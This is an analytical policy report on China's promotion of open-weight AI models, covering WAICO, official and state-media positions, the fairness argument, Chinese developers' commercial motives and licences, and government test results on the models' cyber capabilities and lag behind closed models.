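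WAICO could start out very small. Its agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it, and two-thirds of members make a quorum. Two governments could therefore at first take decisions for a body that claims to speak for the world. Members pay contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and the governing Council may also accept money from companies and individuals. Magliveras believes the founders have Asia and Africa in mind more than the West. In *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?*, Lim and Wen (2026) of Singapore's *Straits Times* note that many analysts see WAICO as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI. They also mention a commentary published on the day of the signing by an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. It promised "another order", with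 an open-source AI ecosystem that pools the strength of all countries.

### Who blames closed models

None of the four main texts identifies closed models as the problem. The 2023 Initiative comes closest, where the foreign ministry opposed "technological monopolies". But that sentence is about disruption of the global supply chain and lists monopolies alongside coercive measures by single states, so it probably refers more to American export controls than to Anthropic's decision not to release its weights. Xi said in 2026 that AI should not be a solo performance by one country. He was objecting to concentration, and cheap access to closed models could also address that objection.

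State media are much blunter. Xinhua's article of 29 July said the Western "closed" path creates an oligopoly. Two days later Evan Freidin, an opinion writer for the English-language state newspaper China Daily, contrasted AI as a tool for everyone with an American model "controlled by the elite". The newspaper's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) does concede that open weights carry a risk of misuse. Researchers at Chinese think tanks are more guarded. Wang and Jiang, of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, write that advantages in computing power, data and models are concentrated in a few countries and leading companies, while developing countries struggle with high costs of access. They do not blame this imbalance on closed weights alone.

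The table uses the test from the first section to show whether an actor disputes that dangerous weights should be withheld, disputes how that norm applies, or adopts the norm on different terms.

| Text | What it opposes | Conditions on openness | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | No release practice | None specific to open source | Older than the norm |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Monopolies, exclusive groups, coercive measures | None specific to open source | Contests validity, but only by implication |
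| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Technology barriers | Compliance system, safety guidelines, "non-sensitive" resources | Possible localization |
| Xi's speech, 17 July 2026 | Overstretched national security | AI must stay under human control | Contests application, mainly by states |
| Chair's Statement, July 2026 | Uneven resources and unfair distribution of power | Responsible release, companies' own choices, intellectual property | Closest to localization |
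| Xinhua and China Daily, late July 2026 | Closed Western models | A general call for responsibility; an admission of misuse risk | Contests validity openly |

Two of these entries are debatable. In his remark on overstretched security, Xi accepts that security can justify some limits but objects to stretching them too far, so the remark counts as a dispute over application. However, it was aimed at governments and might not cover an American company that withholds a model on its own initiative. The Action Plan and the Chair's Statement would be clear cases of localization if they told developers to hold back a model that failed a safety test, but they only say that openness should be responsible and safe, without specifying who decides.

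The difference between officials and state media matters for diplomacy. A foreign negotiator who read only Xinhua would conclude that China rejects withholding in principle, but China could support common safety tests without contradicting the Chair's Statement. State media may be saying what officials think but prefer not to sign, or journalists may have simplified a cautious policy, and the texts alone cannot show which.

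### The fairness argument

Put together from these texts, the case for publishing weights runs as follows:

1. A few countries and companies hold most of the benefits of AI.
2. Access to AI is a matter of justice between states.
3. Open weights give countries that access.
4. Access helps countries to build AI capacity of their own.
5. Broad release should therefore be the default.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI is concentrated in a few countries. Freidin writes in China Daily that only China and the United States have the resources to develop it on a large scale. In June 2026, a US order cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, which showed how quickly a government can use that concentration. But Freidin's remark puts China among the few, which makes it awkward for China to speak for the rest. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks China's claim to belong to the developing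 world is becoming harder to sustain as its economic power grows. Publishing weights gives other countries the model, but not the chips, data centres and expertise needed to train the next one.

The texts assert that access is a matter of justice but give little argument for it. Xi hinted at one when he said that AI "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". Language models learn from text written by people all over the world, so those people could claim a share in the result. This argument is reasonable, but it supports sharing the benefits, not necessarily the weights. A cheap hosted service or a fund that pays for AI services in poorer countries would also share the benefits. A case for sharing weights in particular also has to appeal to independence, meaning that a country should not have to rely on a foreign company's permission. The 2023 Initiative comes close to this argument when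 it refers to an equal right to *develop* AI as well as to use it.

A second difficulty is that if states have equal claims to the benefits of AI, they presumably also have equal claims to protection from its dangers. A country with few security specialists may take longer than the United States to repair its hospitals' software after someone publishes a model that is good at finding flaws. The people most in need of access could then also be among the most exposed. A case based on fairness would require weighing these two claims against each other, which the official texts do not do. The texts also frame access as a right of states, but a government that gains access to a model might not pass the benefit on to its citizens.

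### Whether open weights give access

Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, the largest share, according to platform figures cited by Xinhua. Xinhua also repeats a claim by People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that worldwide downloads of Chinese open-weight language models have passed 10 billion. Each download is a request for a model's files, so an automated system that fetches the same model every night is counted many times, while thousands of people may use one downloaded copy through a hosting company. The totals show that the models circulate widely, but they are weak evidence of who benefits or in which countries.

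Scientific papers give a better picture of actual use. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Zackary Dunivin, a sociologist at the University of Stuttgart, searched 21 million papers for the names of language models. He then trained software to identify papers whose authors had used a model in their research, rather than only mentioning one or acknowledging AI help with their writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. He focused mainly on papers that used a single family of models, because choosing one model shows a clearer preference than comparing ten.

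In the first half of 2026, 44 per cent of these single-family papers used an open-weight family. Chinese families made up about 60 per cent of those open-weight choices. Qwen appeared in 22 per cent of all the single-family papers, DeepSeek in 3 per cent, and Meta's Llama, whose share was declining, in 9 per cent. The share using OpenAI's GPT models had fallen from 81 per cent in 2023 to 44 per cent.

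Much of this use is in China. After adjusting for research field and date, Dunivin estimated that authors at Chinese institutions chose a Chinese open-weight family in 37 per cent of their papers in 2026. For papers with no visible link to China, the figure was 9 per cent, up from 0.3 per cent in 2023. Those papers still used other open-weight models about twice as often as Chinese ones. Because researchers at Chinese institutions did not favor non-Chinese open models, Dunivin concludes that they were choosing particular products rather than openness as a principle.

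The country figures are uncertain because Dunivin could find an author's country for only about 40 per cent of the single-family papers that used Qwen in 2026. More seriously for the fairness argument, he did not separate rich countries from poor ones, so laboratories in Munich and Nairobi both count as having no link to China.

Some governments have also built on Chinese weights. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, then Japan's largest model, with money from Geniac, a national AI programme. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the Japanese laboratory Abeja used Qwen for a model that Geniac also funded, and that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen. Malaysia announced in 2025 that its national AI system would run on DeepSeek.

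These are good examples of what open weights make possible. Japan and Singapore have no frontier developer, and neither had to ask Alibaba or DeepSeek for help before adapting a model. But they are also two of the richest countries in Asia, with plenty of engineers and data centres. The fairness argument is about countries like Zambia and the Maldives, where the published evidence is thin. Malaysia's announcement is more relevant, but it is not evidence that the system works or that people use it.

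Free weights are of little use to poorer countries that lack the hardware to run them. Most universities can't obtain the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for K3, and Webster puts the cost of running the most capable models at full capacity in the millions of dollars.

One reply is that most users don't need the largest models. Alibaba has published Qwen models in many sizes, some small enough to run on a laptop. A small model that a local team has trained on its own language may serve a clinic or school better than a huge one that answers in English. This reply is strong, but it weakens the case for publishing frontier weights. Google and OpenAI also publish smaller models, which the Western norm allows. If small models provide most of the fairness benefit, a government can take fairness seriously and still want the weights of the largest models withheld.

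Another reply is that companies with data centres can host the large models for everyone else. Anyone with an internet connection can then rent K3, at what Xinhua says is one-third the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If several hosts compete, customers can also switch when a government orders one of them to stop serving foreigners. Renting still falls short of the independence that the 2023 Initiative promised, but a choice of hosts is probably the most that a country unable to afford the hardware can expect from a frontier model in the near future.

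### Whether access builds capacity

Geneva hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the same week Yu spoke there. All 193 member states were entitled to a seat, and Brookings describes the dialogue as the first international AI forum to bring them together with companies, researchers and civil society. The co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of the discussions. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, they stressed that developing countries need to move beyond access to AI and build the capacity to develop, shape and govern it. Participants called for computing power, data, skills and stronger institutions.

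By this standard, open weights are useful but incomplete. They let a local team fine-tune a model, measure its errors in a neglected language and keep a fixed version for later research. Some evidence suggests that people use this freedom. By March 2026, users had published more altered versions of Alibaba's models on Hugging Face than of Google's and Meta's combined. Altered versions are better evidence of capacity than downloads because someone had to make them, although many are only compressed copies.

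Open weights are not enough to learn how to build a model from scratch, because Chinese developers, like most Western ones, usually withhold their training data and much of their procedure. Dunivin therefore warns against confusing open weights with open science. Defenders can rightly answer that technical reports reveal part of the method and that a closed model would reveal less. A country that has modified Qwen also has more skills than one that only subscribes to a model, but full open source would do more to build capacity.

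China has promised other help. Xi announced 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, the use of a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, and cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The training places come to about a thousand a year for the whole developing world. The weather system may well save lives, but receiving a finished Chinese product does not necessarily teach a country to make its own.

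#### Politics in the weights

Webster notes that Chinese developers also build "some degree of political discipline" into the weights, so anyone who downloads a model gets some of it too. A newspaper in Lusaka that uses such a model to summarise world events could repeat its omissions without noticing them. These political limits are hard to reconcile with Xi's appeal, in the third point of his speech, for AI that does not erode the diversity of cultures.

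Anyone who has the weights can change such behaviour by fine-tuning, which customers of a closed service generally can't do. But they first have to know what to look for, and a small team may not find every topic the model evades. Defenders can also say that American models carry American assumptions, which is a fair reason for a country to want weights it can alter, whoever made them. Still, an omission required by a state is different from a bias the developer failed to notice.

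Costigan questions whether the promise of diversity extends to Taiwan. Taiwan is developing a language model from its government's data, its minority languages and the traditional characters that mainland China no longer uses, partly to depend less on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine that Beijing would support this, although it is exactly the kind of local effort the speech praised.

#### Dependence on the publisher

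A country that builds on Qwen will want better versions later, but no one has promised to provide them. Alibaba released the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only as a hosted service, which Webster thinks it did for business reasons. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its largest models while seeking a share of the revenue of outside companies that host them. Users abroad have no say in such decisions, whatever the developer's motives, and the Chinese government could also make them.

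Schaefer sees a strategy here, describing the popularity of Chinese tools as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, with WAICO as one of the channels. Homeland Security Newswire warns that an organisation that spreads a resource can also ration it. Beijing and the developers would have that power, but WAICO itself seems poorly equipped to ration models because none of the functions Magliveras lists would give it control over a company's models.

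Depending on published weights is still less risky than depending on a hosted service, which can end at once. If Alibaba stopped publishing tomorrow, Sea-Lion would keep working, and Singapore would have months or years to move to another base model. The loss would grow as the old weights became outdated, and it would be greater for a country whose engineers knew only Chinese tools. Dunivin writes that dependence in science is being "distributed rather than dissolved", and the same seems true for governments. Several suppliers are safer than one, provided that some of them keep publishing.

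### What recipients say

Foreign leaders have endorsed the complaint about concentration more clearly than the remedy. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand spoke after Xi in Shanghai. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that they and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted all countries to share and govern AI technologies and hoped WAICO would help narrow the gap between North and South. This summary does not mention open source, and it is weak evidence of what any of the four thinks because the host wrote it and combined their views.

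According to Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, Guterres praised China's open-source models as valuable for the world and called open source essential for accessibility. In the same remarks he asked for affordable computing, wider training and mutually recognised governance standards between countries, including standards for testing models. He evidently thought that countries would need more than open weights, and that open models would still need testing.

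Governments' actions are probably a better guide than what their leaders say at a conference. Singapore and Japan have used Chinese weights without adopting China's argument for making them free. Costigan expects the offer to appeal to countries without their own frontier laboratories, which is most of the world. Schaefer finds it more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations, but won't believe that WAICO is gaining ground until a broader range of countries has joined.

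### Release as the default

Even if the first four premises hold, they support openness only as a default, which a serious enough danger could override. The fairness argument and the Western norm therefore lead to the same decision about many models. Neither gives a reason to withhold a small model that helps a clinic translate its leaflets, and a defender of the fairness argument could accept that a model able to break into well-protected systems should stay closed for a time. They differ on the burden of proof. Under the norm, the developer must justify releasing the model, while under the fairness argument, whoever wants it withheld must justify withholding it. This difference matters most for models such as K3, which are close to the frontier and whose dangers are uncertain.

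Chinese officials have not said how much danger would be enough to override the default. The closest they have come is to demand safeguards, and that demand has won wider agreement. On 24 July 2026, a forum of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group, whose members include the United States, met in the Chinese city of Chengdu. APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) encourages members to support open-source models that have strong safeguards in development and deployment. Both Beijing and Washington can accept that wording because it does not specify what to do about a model whose safeguards any user can remove.

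## Why DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish weights

Chinese officials defend open weights as fair to poorer countries, but companies choose which models to publish. The companies' founders also say AI should be affordable for everyone, but they talk much more about keeping good engineers, catching up with American laboratories and earning enough to continue.

### What the founders say

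In July 2024, half a year before R1 made DeepSeek famous, an interviewer asked its founder, Liang Wenfeng, how the company could protect innovations that it gave away. Liang replied, in the translation published in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that closed technology gives only a temporary advantage, since OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that had learned how to innovate. He added that the company lost nothing by publishing, and that engineers were proud when others followed their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that DeepSeek would not switch to closed source.

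Liang made a more commercial case to investors in 2026, during DeepSeek's first outside fundraising. A Chinese transcript of a four-hour meeting with them, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, began to circulate in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, and Bloomberg had not verified it when it published *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). But Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his remarks, and that he had promised investors in at least one meeting to keep developing open-source models. The transcript is therefore probably a fair guide to his views, if not to his exact words.

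According to the transcript, Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's vision requires open source, whereas a competitor, whose name is blanked out, seemed to publish only because it had to. He also argued that openness is good business. AI might one day account for a tenth of the economy, he said, and everyone else would resist a company that tried to keep all of that for itself. He predicted that a company that wants 5 per cent of world output will lose to one that is content with 1 per cent. He said DeepSeek would "probably" publish even its strongest model, because he saw no clear benefit in closing it, which is a weaker commitment than his promise of 2024.

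None of this addresses the Western argument about misuse. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that DeepSeek is trying to build, never came up in the four hours. In these statements, Liang gives reasons for publishing, but he neither rejects the norm against publishing dangerous weights nor says that it doesn't apply to DeepSeek.

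Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, rejects the norm on safety grounds. In an internal memo described in The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, he wrote that frontier AI should remain broadly accessible and that real safety comes from participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. In its published praise of openness, Moonshot does not dispute the norm on those grounds.

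Tang's argument resembles an old one about open-source software, that more readers will find more flaws. It works less well for weights because nobody can read trillions of numbers as a programmer reads code. Tang seems aware of the problem. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reports that in a July letter to employees he made "extreme safety governance" one of four technical priorities and singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its decisions. If that research succeeds, outsiders with the weights could check a model much more thoroughly, though they still could not recall a dangerous copy.

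### How free weights can pay

A company that is behind can gain from publishing if its competitors publish too. If a laboratory releases a cheaper way to run a model, its rivals can adopt the method without repeating the failed experiments, improve it and publish their own versions, which the first laboratory can then use. DeepSeek's V2 model, for example, introduced a technique that cut one of the main demands on memory to between 5 and 13 per cent of the usual amount. Liang estimated in 2024 that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, so they had a lot to gain from sharing such savings. He told the investors that he would gladly help even Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot to reproduce DeepSeek's work.

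American laboratories can read the same papers, though, so this helps Chinese companies catch up only if they learn more from it than the leaders do. At an event in January 2026, prominent Chinese researchers and executives debated whether it has narrowed the gap, among other questions. ChinaTalk translated the discussion in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

Publishing weights can also win trust. A foreign bank may refuse to send customer data to an unfamiliar company in Hangzhou, but it can download the company's model, test it and run it on its own machines. As more engineers get used to the model, the company becomes better known, which makes it easier to raise money and hire people. Webster thinks other Chinese startups learned this from the attention DeepSeek received.

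DeepSeek drew its talent mostly from within China, since Liang said in 2024 that nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad. He told investors that keeping the team together was the company's only core interest. The recognition researchers get from open releases helps with that, but he added that generous share options had recently removed much of the risk of losing them. DeepSeek therefore has less need to publish weights to retain its researchers.

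#### Selling a service around a free model

Alibaba can use Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business. A firm that builds a product on the free model may eventually need more computing power than it owns. It can then rent that power from Alibaba, and perhaps buy storage and databases as well. But another cloud company can host the same weights and take the customer.

DeepSeek has the same problem on a larger scale because it has released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence. It earns nothing when other companies run these models on their own hardware, and most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay to use its API.

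According to the transcript, Liang told investors why free weights do not ruin this business. DeepSeek sets its prices so that new hardware pays for itself in about ten months and would bring in six times its cost over a five-year life. Liang claimed that other hosts have much higher costs and can't make a profit at DeepSeek's prices. But if DeepSeek set prices for a hundredfold return, a host with twenty times its costs could undercut it.

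Publishing the weights therefore limits DeepSeek's prices to roughly what the next most efficient host would need to charge. DeepSeek gives up little as long as it runs its models far more cheaply than anyone else, but it would give up much more if a competitor caught up. DeepSeek's own figures for R1, from February 2025, are consistent with Liang's account. ChinaTalk reports them as income of 562,027 dollars a day and a profit of 545 per cent of costs, which makes income about six and a half times costs. But the argument depends on rivals being unable to match those costs, and that claim also comes from DeepSeek.

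#### Letting others supply the chips

Developers need chips to train new models and to serve customers, and American export controls make the best chips hard for Chinese companies to buy. According to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, demand for K3 strained Moonshot's capacity within 48 hours, so the company paused new subscriptions. Once the weights were public, hosting companies could use their own chips to serve the customers Moonshot could not. The licence gave Moonshot a way to earn money from those hosts.

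The shortage of computing power explains less about why DeepSeek publishes weights. According to the transcript, DeepSeek has the computing power of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them newly delivered, while training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of the newer GB300 chips. But Liang expected business sales to depend ultimately on demand, not computing power. The shortage limits DeepSeek's research more than its sales, and publishing weights does not give its researchers more chips.

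### The Kimi K3 licence

Some press accounts call K3's licence a plain MIT licence, while others say that it demands a share of hosting companies' revenue. Neither description is quite right. The licence begins with a grant much like MIT's, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model free of charge. Moonshot AI then adds conditions for large businesses:

- Hosting companies above the 20-million-dollar threshold need a separate agreement.
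- Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.
- Neither condition applies to internal use, or to customers who reach the model through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

The hosting threshold counts all of a group's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. A large cloud company therefore needs Moonshot's agreement to host K3 even if hardly anyone uses it there. A hospital of any size can run K3 for its own staff without owing anything.

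Moonshot asks for a share of revenue when it negotiates the separate agreements, and seeks up to 30 per cent in some of them, according to a Reuters report of 7 August relayed by the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. The licence does not mention revenue sharing. Chinasoft International, a Chinese technology company, has disclosed a revenue-sharing arrangement, and the American host DigitalOcean has confirmed a commercial agreement. Neither has published a percentage.

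Moonshot's terms have become stricter. Willison (2026) notes that the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only the display requirement to the MIT text. A year later, Moonshot also wanted control over the companies most likely to profit from its model. The new agreements create legal risk for Moonshot because, as Interconnected's *Kimi’s Tightrope* points out, contracts with American companies expose it to American law. A company that released its weights without conditions would avoid most of that risk.

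### Alibaba's changes of course

Alibaba is the most useful test of motives because it published some of its strongest models in 2026 and withheld others. It kept the best Qwen 3.6 model closed, but by 17 August it had returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8 Max, while seeking a revenue share like Moonshot's. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that by November Alibaba had unveiled a newer flagship without publishing its weights, so users could not download the full version.

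Neither Webster nor Ding and Anderson quote an explanation from Alibaba for any of these decisions. Webster interprets the Qwen 3.6 decision as commercial, based on Alibaba's size. Alibaba has far more infrastructure than the startups, so it can serve more customers itself, and it has other cloud services to sell them. If its best model is available only from Alibaba, customers have a reason to go there.

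The same interest can explain why Alibaba then published Qwen 3.8 Max. Moonshot had just shown that hosting companies would sign agreements to sell an open-weight model. With a revenue share, Alibaba could earn money even when a customer chose a competing cloud. K3 may also have put pressure on Alibaba, since a closed Qwen would have competed with a strong model that anyone could download.

Alibaba's reasons for withholding weights in the autumn are less clear. Ding and Anderson link the decision to a wider effort by Chinese developers to make their models less useful for cyberattacks, after the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of the most dangerous tools. Alibaba had already reduced the offensive abilities of its recent models, but a user with the weights might train some of those abilities back in. The ministry's draft could also restrict "world-leading" models abroad, whether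 or not they were good at hacking. Alibaba could have withheld the weights out of caution, in anticipation of the rules, or to help its cloud sales, and any of these motives would explain the decision.

A principled commitment to openness cannot explain every release decision. A company with that commitment might still withhold a dangerous model, but Qwen 3.6 came out months before the ministry's proposal, and Alibaba probably kept it closed for commercial reasons.

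### Testing principle against business

A company that publishes weights on principle should keep doing so even when it takes the lead, when it has enough chips to serve everyone itself, and when it loses money by being open, while one that publishes for business reasons should become more closed in each case.

| Developer | When it leads | When it has plenty of chips | When revenue is at stake |
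|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Untested; Liang expects to publish the best model, "probably" | Untested; it is buying as many as it can at a fair price | Keeps the MIT licence, but says openness costs it no revenue |
| Alibaba | Untested worldwide | Has the most infrastructure of the four and withheld two flagships | Sought a revenue share, then withheld the next flagship |
| Moonshot | Untested worldwide | Untested; it ran short and published | Published, under a stricter licence |
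| Z.ai | Untested worldwide | No clear evidence | Allowed free commercial use of GLM-5.2 |

None of the four has clearly led the world, so none has faced the most revealing test, which is whether it would publish the weights of a leading model. Moonshot published K3 while admitting that it trailed two American models. A company in that position gives up less by publishing than OpenAI would by publishing Astra, because customers who want the best model will go elsewhere anyway.

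The evidence on chips favours the business explanation, but it rests on one comparison. Alibaba, the company best able to serve its own users, twice withheld the weights of its best model, while startups with less capacity kept publishing theirs. Alibaba also differs from the startups in age, size and range of products, any of which could explain the difference. DeepSeek may soon provide a cleaner test. If it keeps publishing weights after spending its new money on chips, a chip shortage was not the reason for its openness.

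The developers differ most in their approach to revenue. Moonshot behaves like a business that values openness but wants to be paid for it. Its licence places almost no restrictions on researchers, small firms and internal users, so it is a compromise rather than a retreat from openness. The business explanation fits Alibaba best.

Z.ai's record so far supports Tang's words. GLM-5.2 is free to download and commercialise, and Z.ai promises "technical access without borders" in its model card, according to Forkast. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* reports that Tang has also told his staff that AGI research comes before short-term commercial gains. But a permissive licence could equally be a way for a smaller company to win users from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and Z.ai has not yet had to choose between its principle and a large income.

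DeepSeek has the strongest claim to be publishing weights on principle. Liang told the investors that it had cut one model's price to a quarter of what it had been, to cheers from the staff, and that doubling current prices would nearly double revenue because customers would use the models almost as much as before. An entrepreneur has little to gain from telling investors this unless he means it. But he was describing a sacrifice on price. By his own account, publishing the weights costs DeepSeek nothing at such low prices, so its record doesn't show whether it would keep publishing them if that became expensive.

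DeepSeek's fundraising broke with founder Liang Wenfeng's earlier principle, as described by Sinocism (2026), of no fundraising, no stock-market listing and no commercialisation. The company has also begun preparing for a listing. In The Low Down's English version of the investors' questions, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, Liang says that DeepSeek, unlike the American research laboratory Bell Labs, has to make money, and that if technical progress stopped, it would put everything into selling access to its models. Competitors hosting those same models would then threaten its main business, and shareholders would have good reason to ask why DeepSeek was helping them by publishing its weights.

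### The influence of the state

Beijing has a small financial stake in DeepSeek. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put in 1 billion yuan of the more than 50 billion that DeepSeek raised, about 2 per cent of the round. Liang put in 20 billion and Tencent 10 billion. Liang told investors that the government would not give him "a single cent", which ChinaTalk reads mainly as a promise to manage money carefully. DeepSeek committed to open source before the state fund invested.

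The state does not need shares to influence a company, since founders presumably believe, as Webster does, that the state can block a release. Officials also had reasons to welcome open releases, which brought China goodwill and put pressure on expensive American competitors. DeepSeek's interests overlap with Beijing's in other ways. Liang wants to help Chinese chips replace Nvidia's, work he described as a historic mission.

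Shared interests do not show that officials told companies to publish. Alibaba withheld its best Qwen 3.6 model and later chose to release others, which would be surprising if publication were compulsory. Tang defended broad access shortly after Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced open models, so he was not simply repeating the official position. But his memo was internal, and a company might be more careful in public.

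The evidence of state influence is stronger for the restrictions of autumn 2026, when several developers reduced their models' cyber abilities soon after the Commerce Ministry published its proposal. But the companies also had their own reasons. Ding and Anderson quote Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who said that models would reach a threshold "where it’s actually possible to do harm". Yao had worked at OpenAI, and his reasoning resembles that of the American companies that withhold their weights.

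## What tests and incidents show about the risks of Chinese open-weight models

Tests and incidents give some idea of how close Chinese models are to the threshold of harm that Yao Shunyu expects, how well their safeguards hold, and what publishing the weights adds to the risk. Most of the useful evidence is about cyberattacks, and it is much stronger on what the models can do than on the effects of publishing their weights.

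### Cyber capability

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have done much of the public testing. They tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before the promised release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places K3 well below the strongest American models but above Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

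One of the two main tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each milestone, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice, which would let the attacker take over the target. ExploitBench therefore measures how well a model exploits a flaw that someone else has already found.

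K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 used none of the 41 flaws to run its own code, whereas the best models did so with 20 of them on average. This difference matters more than the overall scores because running code can let an attacker take over a system, which can do far more harm than crashing it.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

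UK AISI and CAISI conclude from that one success that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gives it a way in and tells it to attack. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the end. An attacker with many potential victims may not mind failing nine times out of ten, but on a well-monitored network the first failure could alert the owner.

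The two institutes call the assessment preliminary. They ran only a few tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests. The scores therefore compare what the models can do, and an ordinary customer of the American companies would get less help than the scores suggest.

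Later evidence from a newer Chinese model is more worrying. *Open-weight models*, a page listing Epoch AI's research on the subject, summarises a report of 29 October 2026 in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a security repair before users receive the update that contains it. GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly 1,000 dollars to create and would need only one click from the victim.

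This is much the same skill that ExploitBench measures, applied to a browser that millions of people use. The targets and methods differed, so the results are not directly comparable with K3's, but they are a reason not to be too reassured by K3's failures in July.

### The open-weight lag

Researchers also measure how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. UK AISI does this by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the open one and comparing their release dates. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The institute's internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had put the lag at 6 to 10 months.

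The lower end of the estimate comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen require only a general technical background, and eight require an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

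The upper end comes from simulated networks, including The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse on that network than its place in the headline estimate suggests. It performed below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at cyberattacks even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag there was probably more than seven months.

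UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It is also unclear whether a model that stops halfway through an attack lacks the skill for the next step or is unable to keep a long plan going. The institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. It also warns that the estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

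Other estimates cover general ability as well as cyberattacks. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in score was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's separate estimate for cyberattacks, published in October, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Lyptus Research, which measures how long a hacking task would take a human, found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

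CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) estimates that the model's cyber ability is similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and its general ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI estimated that another Chinese model, V4-Pro, was about eight months behind in general ability, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

| Estimate by | What it covers | Open-weight model | Lag |
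|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| UK AISI | The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Probably over 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber ability | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | General ability | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
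| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber ability | Open models generally | About 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best open models from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

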